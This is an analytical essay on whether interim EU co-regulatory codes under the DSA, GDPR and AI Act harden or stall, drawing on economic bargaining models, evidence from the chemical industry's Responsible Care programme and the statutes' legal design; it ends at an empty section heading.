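# Do Interim Co-Regulatory Codes Harden into Enforceable Standards or Stall?

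## What a co-regulatory code is and what it means for one to harden

A co-regulatory code is a set of commitments that companies write or negotiate and that a public authority invites, assesses or relies on. In the European Union, such codes cover advertising, personal data, hate speech and disinformation on online platforms and, most recently, general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Some are interim codes, which their sponsors intend to last only until a law, a technical standard or a regulator's enforcement powers are in place.

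An interim code can become the real rule if regulators start judging companies by it. Its negotiators have then, in practice, written the details of the law without a vote in any parliament. A code can also delay the rule it was supposed to prepare the way for. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, argues that EU lawmakers promised codes on subjects where they lacked the time or will to agree on legal wording, so that they could show action and put off the negotiation. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, warned in July that the EU's disinformation code "risks going nowhere" without enforcement.

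Most of these codes accompany one of three EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 governs how online platforms and search engines handle illegal content and treat their users. Very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also assess and reduce wider risks to society. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk their use poses and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models.

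### From self-regulation to statute

Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a policy statement by the UK communications regulator, sets out a four-point scale. At the bottom there is no regulation, because the market already delivers what the public needs. Under self-regulation, an industry runs its own scheme without formal oversight or a legal backstop. Ofcom's example is the 2004 code in which British mobile operators agreed to classify commercial content and limit young people's access to it. Under co-regulation, industry and a public authority run the scheme together, and the authority usually keeps powers to step in, as with NICAM, the Dutch system for classifying audiovisual media. Under statute, public authorities set and enforce the rules. The DSA's requirement of a yearly independent audit for very large platforms is one such rule.

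The main difference between the two middle positions, self-regulation and co-regulation, is the backstop. In a note reprinted in the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013), Ofcom argued that a backstop body obliges companies to resolve conflicts between their commercial interests and the public interest or face a sanction. Self-regulation lacks that pressure, so it depends on the two interests already being close.

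Other sources divide the scale differently. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis adds quasi-regulation between self-regulation and co-regulation. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), a study of platforms' reports under the disinformation code, treats the models as points on a spectrum, each with its own weakness. Statutes tend to lag behind technology and can be used to disguise censorship. Co-regulation risks capture, where the regulated companies come to steer the regulator, and self-regulation shifts power to private companies with little accountability.

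The EU once had a much narrower official definition of co-regulation. Under the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), which the institutions replaced in 2016, co-regulation existed only where a legislative act entrusted its objectives to recognised parties such as companies or associations. Guidelines that those parties adopted among and for themselves counted as self-regulation. By that test the 2018 disinformation code was self-regulation, since no EU law stood behind it, and Mündges and Park call even the stronger 2022 version self-regulation. Yet the Commission had initiated the code and monitored it. The wider definition, which requires only that an authority invite, assess or rely on the commitments, is more practical here because it covers the same code before and after it gains legal backing, and gaining that backing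 is a large part of what hardening means.

Guidance from the RPC (2025), the British committee that reviews government departments' impact assessments, still treats self-regulation and co-regulation as alternatives to regulation. That label fits the mobile operators' code but fits the newer EU codes poorly, because the DSA, the GDPR and the AI Act apply to a company whether or not it signs a code.

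### Who drafts, who signs and who enforces

"Industry code" may mean a code that companies wrote, promised to follow, or police. Beckers (2022), in *EU Law's Dark Private Legal Space*, describes a case where private parties do nearly everything. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, private codes help to define what is unfair, private bodies may apply the rules, and private parties enforce them. More often, these roles are divided among different parties. *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief on the DSA from the think tank Interface, compares the arrangements under the three laws.

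| Codes under | Who drafts | Who signs | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Industry associations, subject to approval by data protection authorities | Companies in the sector | Authorities, which can withdraw approval or act under the GDPR |
| DSA | Companies and other participants, with the Commission encouraging and facilitating | Platforms, advertising bodies and others | Auditors check very large platforms; the Commission enforces the DSA |
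| AI Act (general-purpose models) | Independent experts, with contributions from industry, academia, civil society and rightsholders | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers under the Act |

The AI code fits the definition of a co-regulatory code only loosely, since the model providers took part in the process but did not draft the code. The DSA codes are closer to the standard case, although Griffin remarks that the Commission may shape the content even there. Interface objects that the Commission both helps create a DSA code and later judges how well it works, with no independent body to review either step.

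In all three rows, the authority mainly enforces the statute. A company is seldom penalized just for breaking a promise in a code, though the breach may count as evidence that it has also broken the law. We can therefore infer little about a company's conduct from its signature. Twitter signed the 2022 disinformation code, but its first report contained so little that Mündges and Park gave it the lowest possible score. Twitter left the code in May 2023.

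### Four dimensions of hardening

Saurugger and Terpan (2019), in *Explaining the transformations of law*, describe how EU rules move between soft and hard law using two properties, how binding a rule is and how strong its enforcement mechanism is. In their account of the EU's budget rules, the limits were binding from the start and only the enforcement hardened. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 bound governments to keep deficits below 3 percent of GDP and debt below 60 percent. But a sanction needed a qualified majority of finance ministers, who were very unlikely to punish one of their own. After the financial crisis, the EU reversed the vote, so that a sanction proposed by the Commission now goes through unless a qualified majority opposes it.

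Two properties may not be enough to describe hardening. *Hardening and softening of country-specific recommendations in the European Semester* (2020), a study of the EU's economic advice to its member states, adds the degree of centralisation. It reports that the recommendations to Belgium and the Netherlands on pensions and wages hardened in some respects and softened in others. Vander Maelen (2022), in *Articles 40-41 GDPR*, analyses data protection codes by obligation, precision and delegation, and by how companies implement them and answer for them. None of these schemes includes membership. This doesn't matter for advice to governments, which cannot opt out of receiving it, but a company can refuse a code, leave it, or accept only some of its commitments (partial subscription). Coverage, meaning which companies have joined a code and which commitments they have accepted, should therefore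 be treated as a separate property.

| Dimension | Where to look | A step up | A step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and strictness of the text | Successive versions of the code | "Reasonable steps" becomes a deadline or a number | A firm commitment becomes optional |
| Legal effect | Statutes and formal decisions | A law allows a regulator to weigh adherence when judging compliance | An authority withdraws its approval |
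| Coverage | Lists of signatories and of the commitments each accepted | New companies sign, or signatories accept more | A company leaves or drops commitments |
| Enforcement and conduct | Audits, rulings, penalties, measurements of company behaviour | A regulator acts on a breach, or companies do more of what they promised | Checks lapse, or performance declines |

EU law contains a similar rough checklist. Article 4a of the audiovisual media directive, in *Chapter II General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*, directs member states towards national codes that the main stakeholders broadly accept and that have clear objectives, independent monitoring and effective sanctions. This list includes coverage, text and enforcement but not legal effect, perhaps because the directive itself supplies some.

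A code can harden on some dimensions and not on others, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that twelve online marketplaces, which together account for 90 percent of sales, sign a code against fake reviews. Each promises to take "reasonable steps" to remove them. No law mentions the code, and a trade association publishes a short report on it every year. Three years later, the signatories agree on a new version that adds commitments to remove fake reviews within 48 hours and publish a count of removals. In the same year, a new consumer law lets the regulator consider the code when it investigates a marketplace. The code's text is now stricter, and its legal effect is greater. But five of the twelve, including the two largest, decline the 48-hour commitment, and the seven that accept it account for only 35 percent of sales. Over the next two years, the regulator opens no investigations,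 and the typical fake review stays online as long as before.

The code has clearly hardened if we look only at the two texts and the new law, but it has weakened if we count signatures, and a shopper would notice no difference. Combining the four dimensions into a single score would require weights, and there is no neutral way to choose them, so it is better to judge each dimension separately.

Coverage falls in the example because signing is voluntary, so a stricter text or a heavier legal consequence gives companies a reason to commit to less. Interface describes a similar case in the disinformation code, which became a formal code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025. Before that date, Google, Microsoft and other companies withdrew from commitments on fact-checking, mainly citing the legal risk that would come with audits. Interface finds that argument weak because a company outside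 the commitment must still show that it deals with the same risks by other means.

### Stalling and replacement

A code stalls when it stays in force, or in preparation, without progress on any of the four dimensions. Establishing this requires comparing the code at two dates and finding the same text, no new legal effect, no wider coverage, no enforcement and no improvement in what companies do. A code that only loses signatories has also stalled. The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR also provided for codes of conduct, but they never became a key element of data protection practice, according to *Codes of (Mis)conduct?*, a study of why that provision disappointed.

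Codes in preparation are harder to classify, because slow work and abandoned work look alike from outside. In 2023 the Commission set up a special group to draft a code on age-appropriate design, which means designing online services with children in mind. Interface reported in November 2025 that it could find no public information on the code's progress. Two years without public information is good evidence that the code has stalled, though a published draft would show otherwise.

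Replacement means that binding rules take over a code's subject, whether or not they keep its content. It requires a legal duty in force on the same subject and for the same kind of company; a bill or a commissioner's speech is not enough. Finding out how much of the code survived requires comparing its commitments with the articles of the law. The EU's 2016 hate speech code consisted mainly of procedures for reporting illegal posts. In Griffin's reading, more detailed articles of the DSA have largely superseded them. The code's signatories nevertheless agreed on a revised version, which gained legal effect when the Commission brought it under the DSA.

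A code can also stall while legislation replaces it. The European Digital Media Observatory, a consortium of research institutions, drafted a code on giving researchers access to platforms' data, intending to seek approval under the GDPR. Griffin reports that, as of 2024, the group had not submitted the code because it lacked the resources to develop it further. Meanwhile, the DSA had made access compulsory for very large platforms. Judged on its own, the code failed, but researchers still gained a binding right of access, even if many practical questions about that right remained open.

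A code is interim if its sponsors intend it to be temporary. Interface classes the general-purpose AI code as transitional, a way for providers to start meeting the Act's duties before more detailed rules exist. Codes under the GDPR instead spell out a law that already applies, and they may stand beside it indefinitely. If a GDPR code goes ten years without becoming stricter, its text has stalled, but it has not lasted longer than intended, as an interim code would have.

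### Few codes, chosen by politics

Better data would only partly overcome the limits of this evidence, because there are few codes and they were not assigned to subjects at random. Ofcom advised regulators to prefer self-regulation where companies share an interest in solving the problem, and to avoid it where individual companies gain by staying out or cheating. If regulators follow that advice, codes are used for easier problems and look more effective than they are. The EU institutions' 2003 agreement tended to have a similar effect, because it ruled out codes where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake.

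Griffin's account of the DSA suggests the opposite bias. Lawmakers left to codes the subjects they could not agree on in time. Those subjects are likely to be contentious, so codes on them may look worse than the instrument deserves. By 2016, when the institutions replaced their agreement, the Commission was already backing a code on hate speech, a subject that plainly involves freedom of expression. Because selection biases results in both directions, we can't correct for it by adjusting every result the same way.

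There is also no record of what would have happened without the codes. The hate speech code may have prepared platforms for the DSA, or it may have relieved pressure for a law that would otherwise have come sooner. The dates fit both explanations. Comparing signatories with companies that stayed out is of limited help, because companies that already do most of what a code requires have the least reason to refuse it. Interface concluded in late 2025 that evidence was still lacking on whether DSA codes change how platforms behave. There was no consistent way to measure their effect, and the platforms' audit reports did not yet cover how well the codes worked.

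## What theory predicts about codes written under threat of law

No record exists of what would have happened without a code, but theories of how companies behave can partly fill that gap. Most of them start from regulatory threat, which is how likely companies think a binding law or penalty is if voluntary action falls short. Economists developed the main models in the 1990s for agreements on pollution.

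### The bargain between a firm and a regulator

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a firm negotiating a voluntary standard. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose one. The firm accepts the voluntary standard if meeting it costs no more than the cost of complying with the law multiplied by the probability that the law passes. Achieving the same result voluntarily is usually cheaper because the firm can choose its own methods.

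Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose that meeting a voluntary standard of strictness s costs the firm s², while a law of strictness S costs it 1.2S². The legislature would set S = 10, so the law would cost the firm 120. If the law has probability p, the firm accepts any standard for which

s² ≤ p × 120.

With a 50 percent chance of a law, the expected cost is 60 and the firm accepts a standard of up to 7.7. If the chance drops to 20 percent, the expected cost falls to 24 and the firm accepts at most 4.9. It would voluntarily accept the full standard of 10 only if the law were at least 83 percent likely.

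If the regulator cares only about average strictness and a law has a 50 percent chance of passing, it expects a strictness of 5 from walking away, so it will refuse any code below that. Both sides would therefore accept any standard between 5 and 7.7, and their bargaining power decides where they settle. If the chance is 20 percent, the range is 2 to 4.9. In this example, the strictest code the regulator can get at 20 percent is laxer than the least strict code it would accept at 50 percent.

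In an earlier paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) show that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. A higher probability of legislation generally raises the level of pollution control in the agreement. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can, but need not, reach the socially best level.

The bargain reflects the threat of legislation at the time the firm signs, but that threat can change afterwards. Glachant notes in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* that regulators have no legal means of enforcing most such agreements. Suppose the firm in the example signs at 7.7 and an election then cuts the chance of a law to 20 percent. Keeping the promise costs 60, while breaking it has an expected cost of 24, so the firm has reason to do less than it promised. Glachant nevertheless finds that unenforceable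 agreements can be better for society than legislation when lobbying of the legislature is very effective, provided neither the polluter nor the regulator heavily discounts the future.

When several firms face the threat of a law, each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000) shows that some firms still have reason to join when the government sets a target for the whole industry and threatens every firm with an emissions tax.

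The numbers above illustrate why. Suppose that ten identical firms must together deliver 60 units, or a law will certainly cost each of them 120. If six sign, each delivers 10 units at a cost of 100. If one of the six leaves, the remaining five would each have to deliver 12 units at a cost of 144, and they would rather accept the law. So each of the six stays, and the other four pay nothing. A seventh signature would not last, since any of the seven could leave without ending the agreement. Partial coverage can therefore be stable, even among firms with identical costs and opinions.

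### Companies that move first

Companies sometimes act before a regulator proposes anything. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treat a political campaign for regulation as a rival's entry into a market. Campaigning takes consumers time and money, so firms can deter it by improving their conduct just enough that a campaign isn't worth the effort.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a law of strictness 10 is worth 10 to the public and that a successful campaign for it would cost the public 3. If the firm has already moved to 7, the public has nothing to gain from campaigning. The firm spends 49 instead of 120, and the public gets 7, the same as it would have got from the law after paying for the campaign. This is a simple case of the welfare result in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which gives conditions under which early action leaves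 nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included. If the public were badly organised and a campaign cost 6, the firm could stop at 4. Voluntary effort therefore depends on how well organised the public is, as well as on the legislature's willingness to act.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership as a proxy for a rising threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. The proxy is imperfect because conservation groups can also put pressure on a company directly, even when no regulation is threatened.

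Early action can also weaken a later agreement. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2011) finds that early action improves social welfare if the regulator's only alternative is a mandate, but reduces it if she opts for a voluntary agreement. A modest first step gives her less reason to push for a law, and the negotiated agreement depends on her pushing for one.

The existence of a code may itself be a sign that the threat of law is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models programmes in which the government offers companies publicity and modest technical help. Governments may turn to such programmes when political opposition has ruled out an environmental tax. Griffin similarly describes lawmakers using codes under the DSA to deal with what they could not settle themselves. In such cases companies would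 have little reason to offer much.

### Once the law has passed and auditors check the code

The pollution models mostly concern a law that might still pass. Several EU codes remain in place after the law has taken effect. The law now applies to every company in scope and gives the code some legal weight. A company then has to decide which of the code's optional measures to keep following.

By the same reasoning, the company compares each measure's audit risk (the chance of failing an audit multiplied by the cost of failure) with its protection (the reduction in expected penalties under the law). It drops every optional measure whose audit risk exceeds its protection. Suppose a failed audit would cost a platform 30. If the platform has a 10 percent chance of failing on a promise to label political advertisements, the audit risk is 3. The promise provides protection worth 8, so the platform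 keeps it. A promise to fund fact-checkers in every country has a 40 percent chance of failure, which makes the audit risk 12. That promise provides protection worth 5, so the platform drops it. Before audits began, neither promise carried audit risk, so the platform could sign both.

A regulator can influence how much protection companies get by participating. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In one, the EPA promised that participation would not affect enforcement, so participants got no relief from normal scrutiny and other companies got no extra scrutiny. Under the later Performance Track programme, members could report less often and got more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water discharge permits.

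If protection does not rise with audit risk, a code should gain legal effect and lose coverage at about the same time. The platforms' withdrawals from fact-checking commitments in 2025 fit this prediction, but a company that no longer wanted to pay fact-checkers would also have withdrawn. What the company does next helps to distinguish the two motives, because a company that fears audits may well continue fact-checking outside the code, while one that wants to save money will stop.

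### Escalation and the shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists and lawyers reached similar conclusions with less mathematics. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to loss of the licence to operate. It moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when the company starts cooperating. A second pyramid covers whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and direct commands backed by automatic punishment at the top.

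In the bargaining model, the threat is a single probability that the company can do little to change after refusing. In the pyramid, the threat comes in steps that depend on the company's conduct. The steps matter because companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is a shutdown will rarely use it over a late report.

Researchers on European governance call the background threat the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to legislate or give orders. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two sectors and found that the threat of legislation made industry willing to regulate itself. Once industry had averted the legislation, only a weak threat remained while it carried out its promises, and the sectors performed differently because their market incentives differed. These findings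 match the prediction about the firm that signed at 7.7, and add that some companies keep their promises because doing so is profitable.

A threat can also cause a code that is already working to fail. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes an attempt to standardise containers that could move between road, rail and water within Europe. Companies that combined rail and road transport reached a preliminary agreement on two designs in 1997. In 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise the designs as European standards and hinted at further legislation to make the industry adopt them. It refused to say what it would do, and rumours spread that it would offer tax incentives or force old containers off the market. The industry found the threat credible, and the standard-setting process began to fail immediately afterwards.

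Meyer argues that the threat exposed the process to political conflict. Transport operators wanted different things, and shipping companies, for example, preferred narrower units. An operator can ignore a voluntary standard it dislikes, but it has good reason to fight one that may become compulsory. Theories of the shadow of hierarchy treat a credible threat as necessary for success, and this case shows at least that it is not sufficient.

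### Tests on chemical plants and air pollution

The best-known test of a code without sanctions concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. The disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Members had to work on reducing waste but could choose their own targets. They assessed themselves once a year with no outside check, and the association had expelled nobody for poor performance.

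King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the total expected for a plant of its size and type. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

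Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms. They also polluted more for their size and sector, so the willing signatories were not the firms already doing most of what the code required. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Few firms joined or left during the period, so the estimate with those controls rests on little data. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not visibly improve its members' performance than that it made them worse.

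The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and a report on members alone would have shown impressive progress. But King and Lenox estimate from firm-level data that the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, and by only about 2 among members. They suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards the firms outside it. They also note that members may have done better on outcomes the study didn't measure, such as worker accidents.

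Responsible Care is better evidence of how a code works without sanctions than of how one works without a threat, because the industry created it out of fear for its reputation. King and Lenox contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The Institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice passed its assessments of plants to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the Commission's backing may not fully explain the Institute's success.

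Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied self-policing, in which a company looks for its own violations and reports them. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

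This result complicates the bargaining model, in which a bigger threat always produces a better promise. A company that makes a promise under direct pressure may be trying to relieve that pressure, while one that volunteers may intend to keep its promise. Regular inspection seems to help in both cases. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' own sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary deterrence. Bryden (2012) reviewed the literature on voluntary agreements and found that some of the most effective were barely voluntary, with substantial disincentives for staying out and sanctions for breaking the terms.

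### Learning and peer pressure

Other scholars think that a code can improve conduct without sanctions. Before testing this view, King and Lenox set out the reasons for it: managers who meet regularly learn cheaper ways to cut pollution, executives dislike looking like laggards in front of their peers, and companies come to regard the code's requirements as normal over time. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe Responsible Care as an attempt to change corporate culture. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of it.

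Adoption in 45 countries shows that the format was popular, but it doesn't show that plants became cleaner. The American emissions data are evidence against the strong form of the view, that members should have outperformed non-members within six years. A weaker form is still tenable, because an earlier study of 16 facilities, which King and Lenox cite, found that the programme most influenced firms that already had some environmental programme and so could use what they learned.

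By 2002 Responsible Care had replaced its original codes with a new management system, and members faced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that his research with Lenox directly helped the programme improve. Supporters of the learning view can cite this as a case of an industry responding to evidence, but the evidence was published criticism, and the industry worried about its reputation. King now holds that effective programmes combine outside threats and impartial checks with forums where members can revise the rules.

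The accounts can be told apart by what they predict for a code over several years.

| Account | What makes a code harden | What happens when the threat fades | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining under threat | A law becomes more likely while companies negotiate | Conduct slips, and the next version is no stricter | Text and conduct improve while a law becomes less likely |
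| Audit risk | A law gives the code legal effect, at the price of coverage | Companies are readier to sign measures that are hard to prove | Companies keep risky optional measures after audits begin |
| Responsive regulation | A regulator visibly moves up a step after a breach | Companies test how much they can get away with | Conduct stays the same after the regulator escalates |
| Learning and peer pressure | Members meet, compare results and revise the rules | Improvement continues | Signatories do no better than similar companies outside |

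Bargaining and learning both predict that the second version of a code will be stricter when a law is approaching, so a stricter version is little help in deciding between the two explanations. The most useful cases are those where the threat of law fell while companies kept meeting, or rose suddenly before they had time to learn anything.

In the simplest bargaining model, one firm and one regulator can always find a deal that both prefer to legislation. This model does not easily explain why binding rules later replaced some codes, so an explanation would have to include free-riding or broken promises. On the learning account, replacement may even be a success if the legislature copied what the signatories had worked out.

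## How European statutes give a voluntary code legal force

The DSA, the GDPR and the AI Act each let adherence to a code count, to some degree, as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. In most of the theories above, by contrast, codes are an alternative to law, and a company signs one in the hope that no law will follow.

A law can give that evidence one of two weights. Suppose it requires AI developers to test their models for serious risks, and a developer runs all five tests listed in a document. If the document carries a presumption of conformity, the regulator must treat the developer as compliant unless it can show why not. If the document is only a benchmark, the regulator compares the developer's conduct with it but can still decide that this model needed a sixth test. Codes under the three laws carry no presumption of conformity and are at most benchmarks.

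### The Digital Services Act: credit for joining and a yearly audit

Under Article 34 of the DSA, very large platforms must assess at least once a year the "systemic risks" their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. It lists eleven kinds of measure they might take, including cooperation with other platforms through a code of conduct.

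Under Article 45, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes. When a significant risk concerns several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them to help draw up a code, together with authorities and civil society groups. The code should have clear objectives and performance indicators. The Commission and the Board assess whether it does, monitor the results and publish their conclusions. The disinformation code went through this process after a request from its signatories in October 2024, according to Hermanns (2025) in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*.

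A favourable assessment doesn't make a code binding. A code's legal weight comes mainly from recital 104, in the introductory part of the Act. In the final text from the Council of the European Union, the Commission may treat adherence to a code as an appropriate way to reduce a risk, but taking part does not in itself create a presumption of compliance. Recital 102 applies the same rule to technical standards, so a platform can't guarantee compliance by following a code or a standard exactly.

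Article 37 also obliges very large platforms to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether they meet their duties under the Act and any commitments they have made in codes. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it has done instead. It must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit. The audits cover codes on systemic risks and advertising but not codes on accessibility for people with disabilities, and Griffin finds no clear reason for the difference.

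Breaking a commitment in a code is still not an offence. If signatories systematically fail to comply, Article 45 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) allows the Commission and the Board to "invite" them to take the necessary action. A fine, which can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, requires a breach of the DSA itself.

Suppose platform A signs a code promising to review reports of fake election accounts within 24 hours, and its auditor finds that reviews usually take four days. The auditor gives a negative opinion on that commitment. The Commission can't fine A for missing the deadline, but it can open a case under Article 35 and use the audit as evidence that A's measures against election manipulation don't work. A might answer that its software removes most fake accounts before anyone reports them. Platform B never signed the code, so its auditor doesn't check whether it meets the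 24-hour deadline. The auditor still checks whether B's measures against election manipulation satisfy Article 35, and B has to defend them without pointing to the code.

The DSA comes closest to compelling a company to sign a code after the company has broken the rules for very large platforms. The platform must then submit a plan to put things right. As Griffin points out, Article 75 allows the plan to include a commitment to join a code. Under recital 145, the Commission should consider whether it does. The platform can leave the code out, but the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments if it finds the plan inadequate.

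### The GDPR: approval first, then a monitoring body

A data protection code has to pass more checks before it has any legal effect. Under Article 40 of the GDPR, an association that represents a category of companies drafts the code and submits it to a national data protection authority. The authority approves the code only if it contains sufficient safeguards. If the code covers processing in several member states, the authority must first obtain an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities.

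After a favourable opinion, the Commission may give the approved code general validity through an implementing act, a binding measure that applies an existing law and needs no new vote in the European Parliament. General validity extends the code's recognition across the EU, but it doesn't oblige companies that haven't joined the code to follow it. It also allows a company outside the EU that is not subject to the GDPR to receive personal data from Europe if it joins the code and makes enforceable promises.

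Article 41 adds a monitoring body, which the authority must accredit. The body has to show that it is independent, knows the sector, has no conflicts of interest and can handle complaints. When a member breaks the code, the body must act, if necessary by suspending or excluding the member, and must tell the authority. The authority can revoke the accreditation, and it can fine a monitoring body that fails to act. A DSA auditor gives an opinion and makes recommendations, but it has no comparable power to suspend or exclude a platform from the code.

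Vander Maelen describes several advantages that the GDPR gives to members of a code. Adherence may help a company show that it meets its general duties, that its data security is adequate, or that a contractor handling data on its behalf offers sufficient guarantees. Authorities must also take compliance with a code into account when they consider an assessment of risky processing, and give it due regard when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large. This wording is firmer than the DSA's, under which the Commission "may" give credit for a code. But under the GDPR, refusing to join a code does not count against a company.

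These articles set out what powers the authorities have, but not how often the authorities use them. The text alone may suggest that data protection codes are the most enforceable of the three kinds, but almost five years after the GDPR began to apply, Vander Maelen could not find a code with general validity for transfers outside the EU.

### The AI Act: a stand-in for a standard

Article 53 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models that pose systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties including testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice that spell out these duties.

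A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The code is therefore interim under the statute, and it has less weight than the standard due to replace it because only following the standard carries a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

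The Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), originally also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". It did not explain what that status would mean for a provider that had not signed the code. Interface's November 2025 comparison still listed an implementing act as the way the AI code might become binding.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amends the AI Act, removed that power by replacing the paragraph that contained it. According to Recital 41, formal approval is not strictly necessary because the codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, used to make this assessment together,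 but now the Commission makes it and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

The amendment left some untidy drafting. Article 53 still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the formal approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 suggests that a positive adequacy assessment is now enough. The recital also cites Article 54(2), on providers' representatives in the EU, apparently in place of Article 55(2), on relying on a code for models with systemic risk. A provider could try to exploit these slips in court, but they are unlikely to matter otherwise.

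Under Article 56(9), the Commission can still set common rules by implementing act if no code was ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The European Parliament and Council left this power in place by replacing only paragraph 6 of the article. They explicitly kept a similar power for codes on labelling AI-generated content, where the Commission loses the power to approve a code but can still write common rules if it judges the code inadequate.

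The Commission can therefore no longer give a code general validity, but it can still impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. In the bargaining model, the power to impose common rules matters more. These rules would bind every provider, and adopting them would require the agreement of member state representatives but no new legislation, so the threat is more credible than the usual one of a law that might take years. The threat is also conditional, because the Commission would have to reverse any finding that a code is adequate before it could replace the code as inadequate. Removing the option of general validity reduces the code's legal effect slightly at most, since the code never had that status and providers can still rely on it.

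### The three designs side by side

| Question | DSA | GDPR | AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | Platforms and other participants, with the Commission facilitating | Industry associations | Independent experts, with contributions from providers and others |
| Who approves? | Nobody formally; the Commission and the Board assess the code | A national authority, after the Board's opinion if the code crosses borders; the Commission may add general validity | Nobody formally since the 2026 amendment; the Commission assesses adequacy |
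| What does signing earn? | Possible credit as a measure against risk | Help in showing compliance, and due regard when an authority considers a fine | A way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists |
| What does a breach cost? | A poor audit opinion, which the Commission can use as evidence | Suspension or exclusion from the code | A weaker claim to have complied |
| Does the code affect a company that refuses to sign? | Yes, an unexplained refusal of the Commission's invitation may count against it | Very little | Yes, it must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance |

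The Commission can fine a model provider that breaks the AI Act up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must consider commitments made in a code when it sets the amount.

As the last row shows, the statutes differ most in how they treat a company that declines to follow a code. Under the GDPR, the company can expect the authority to judge it as if the code did not exist. An article of the AI Act requires a model provider outside the code to show the Commission how it complies by other means. The DSA's rule on refusal appears only in a recital, which has led to a dispute about how voluntary its codes are.

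### Whether a platform can really refuse

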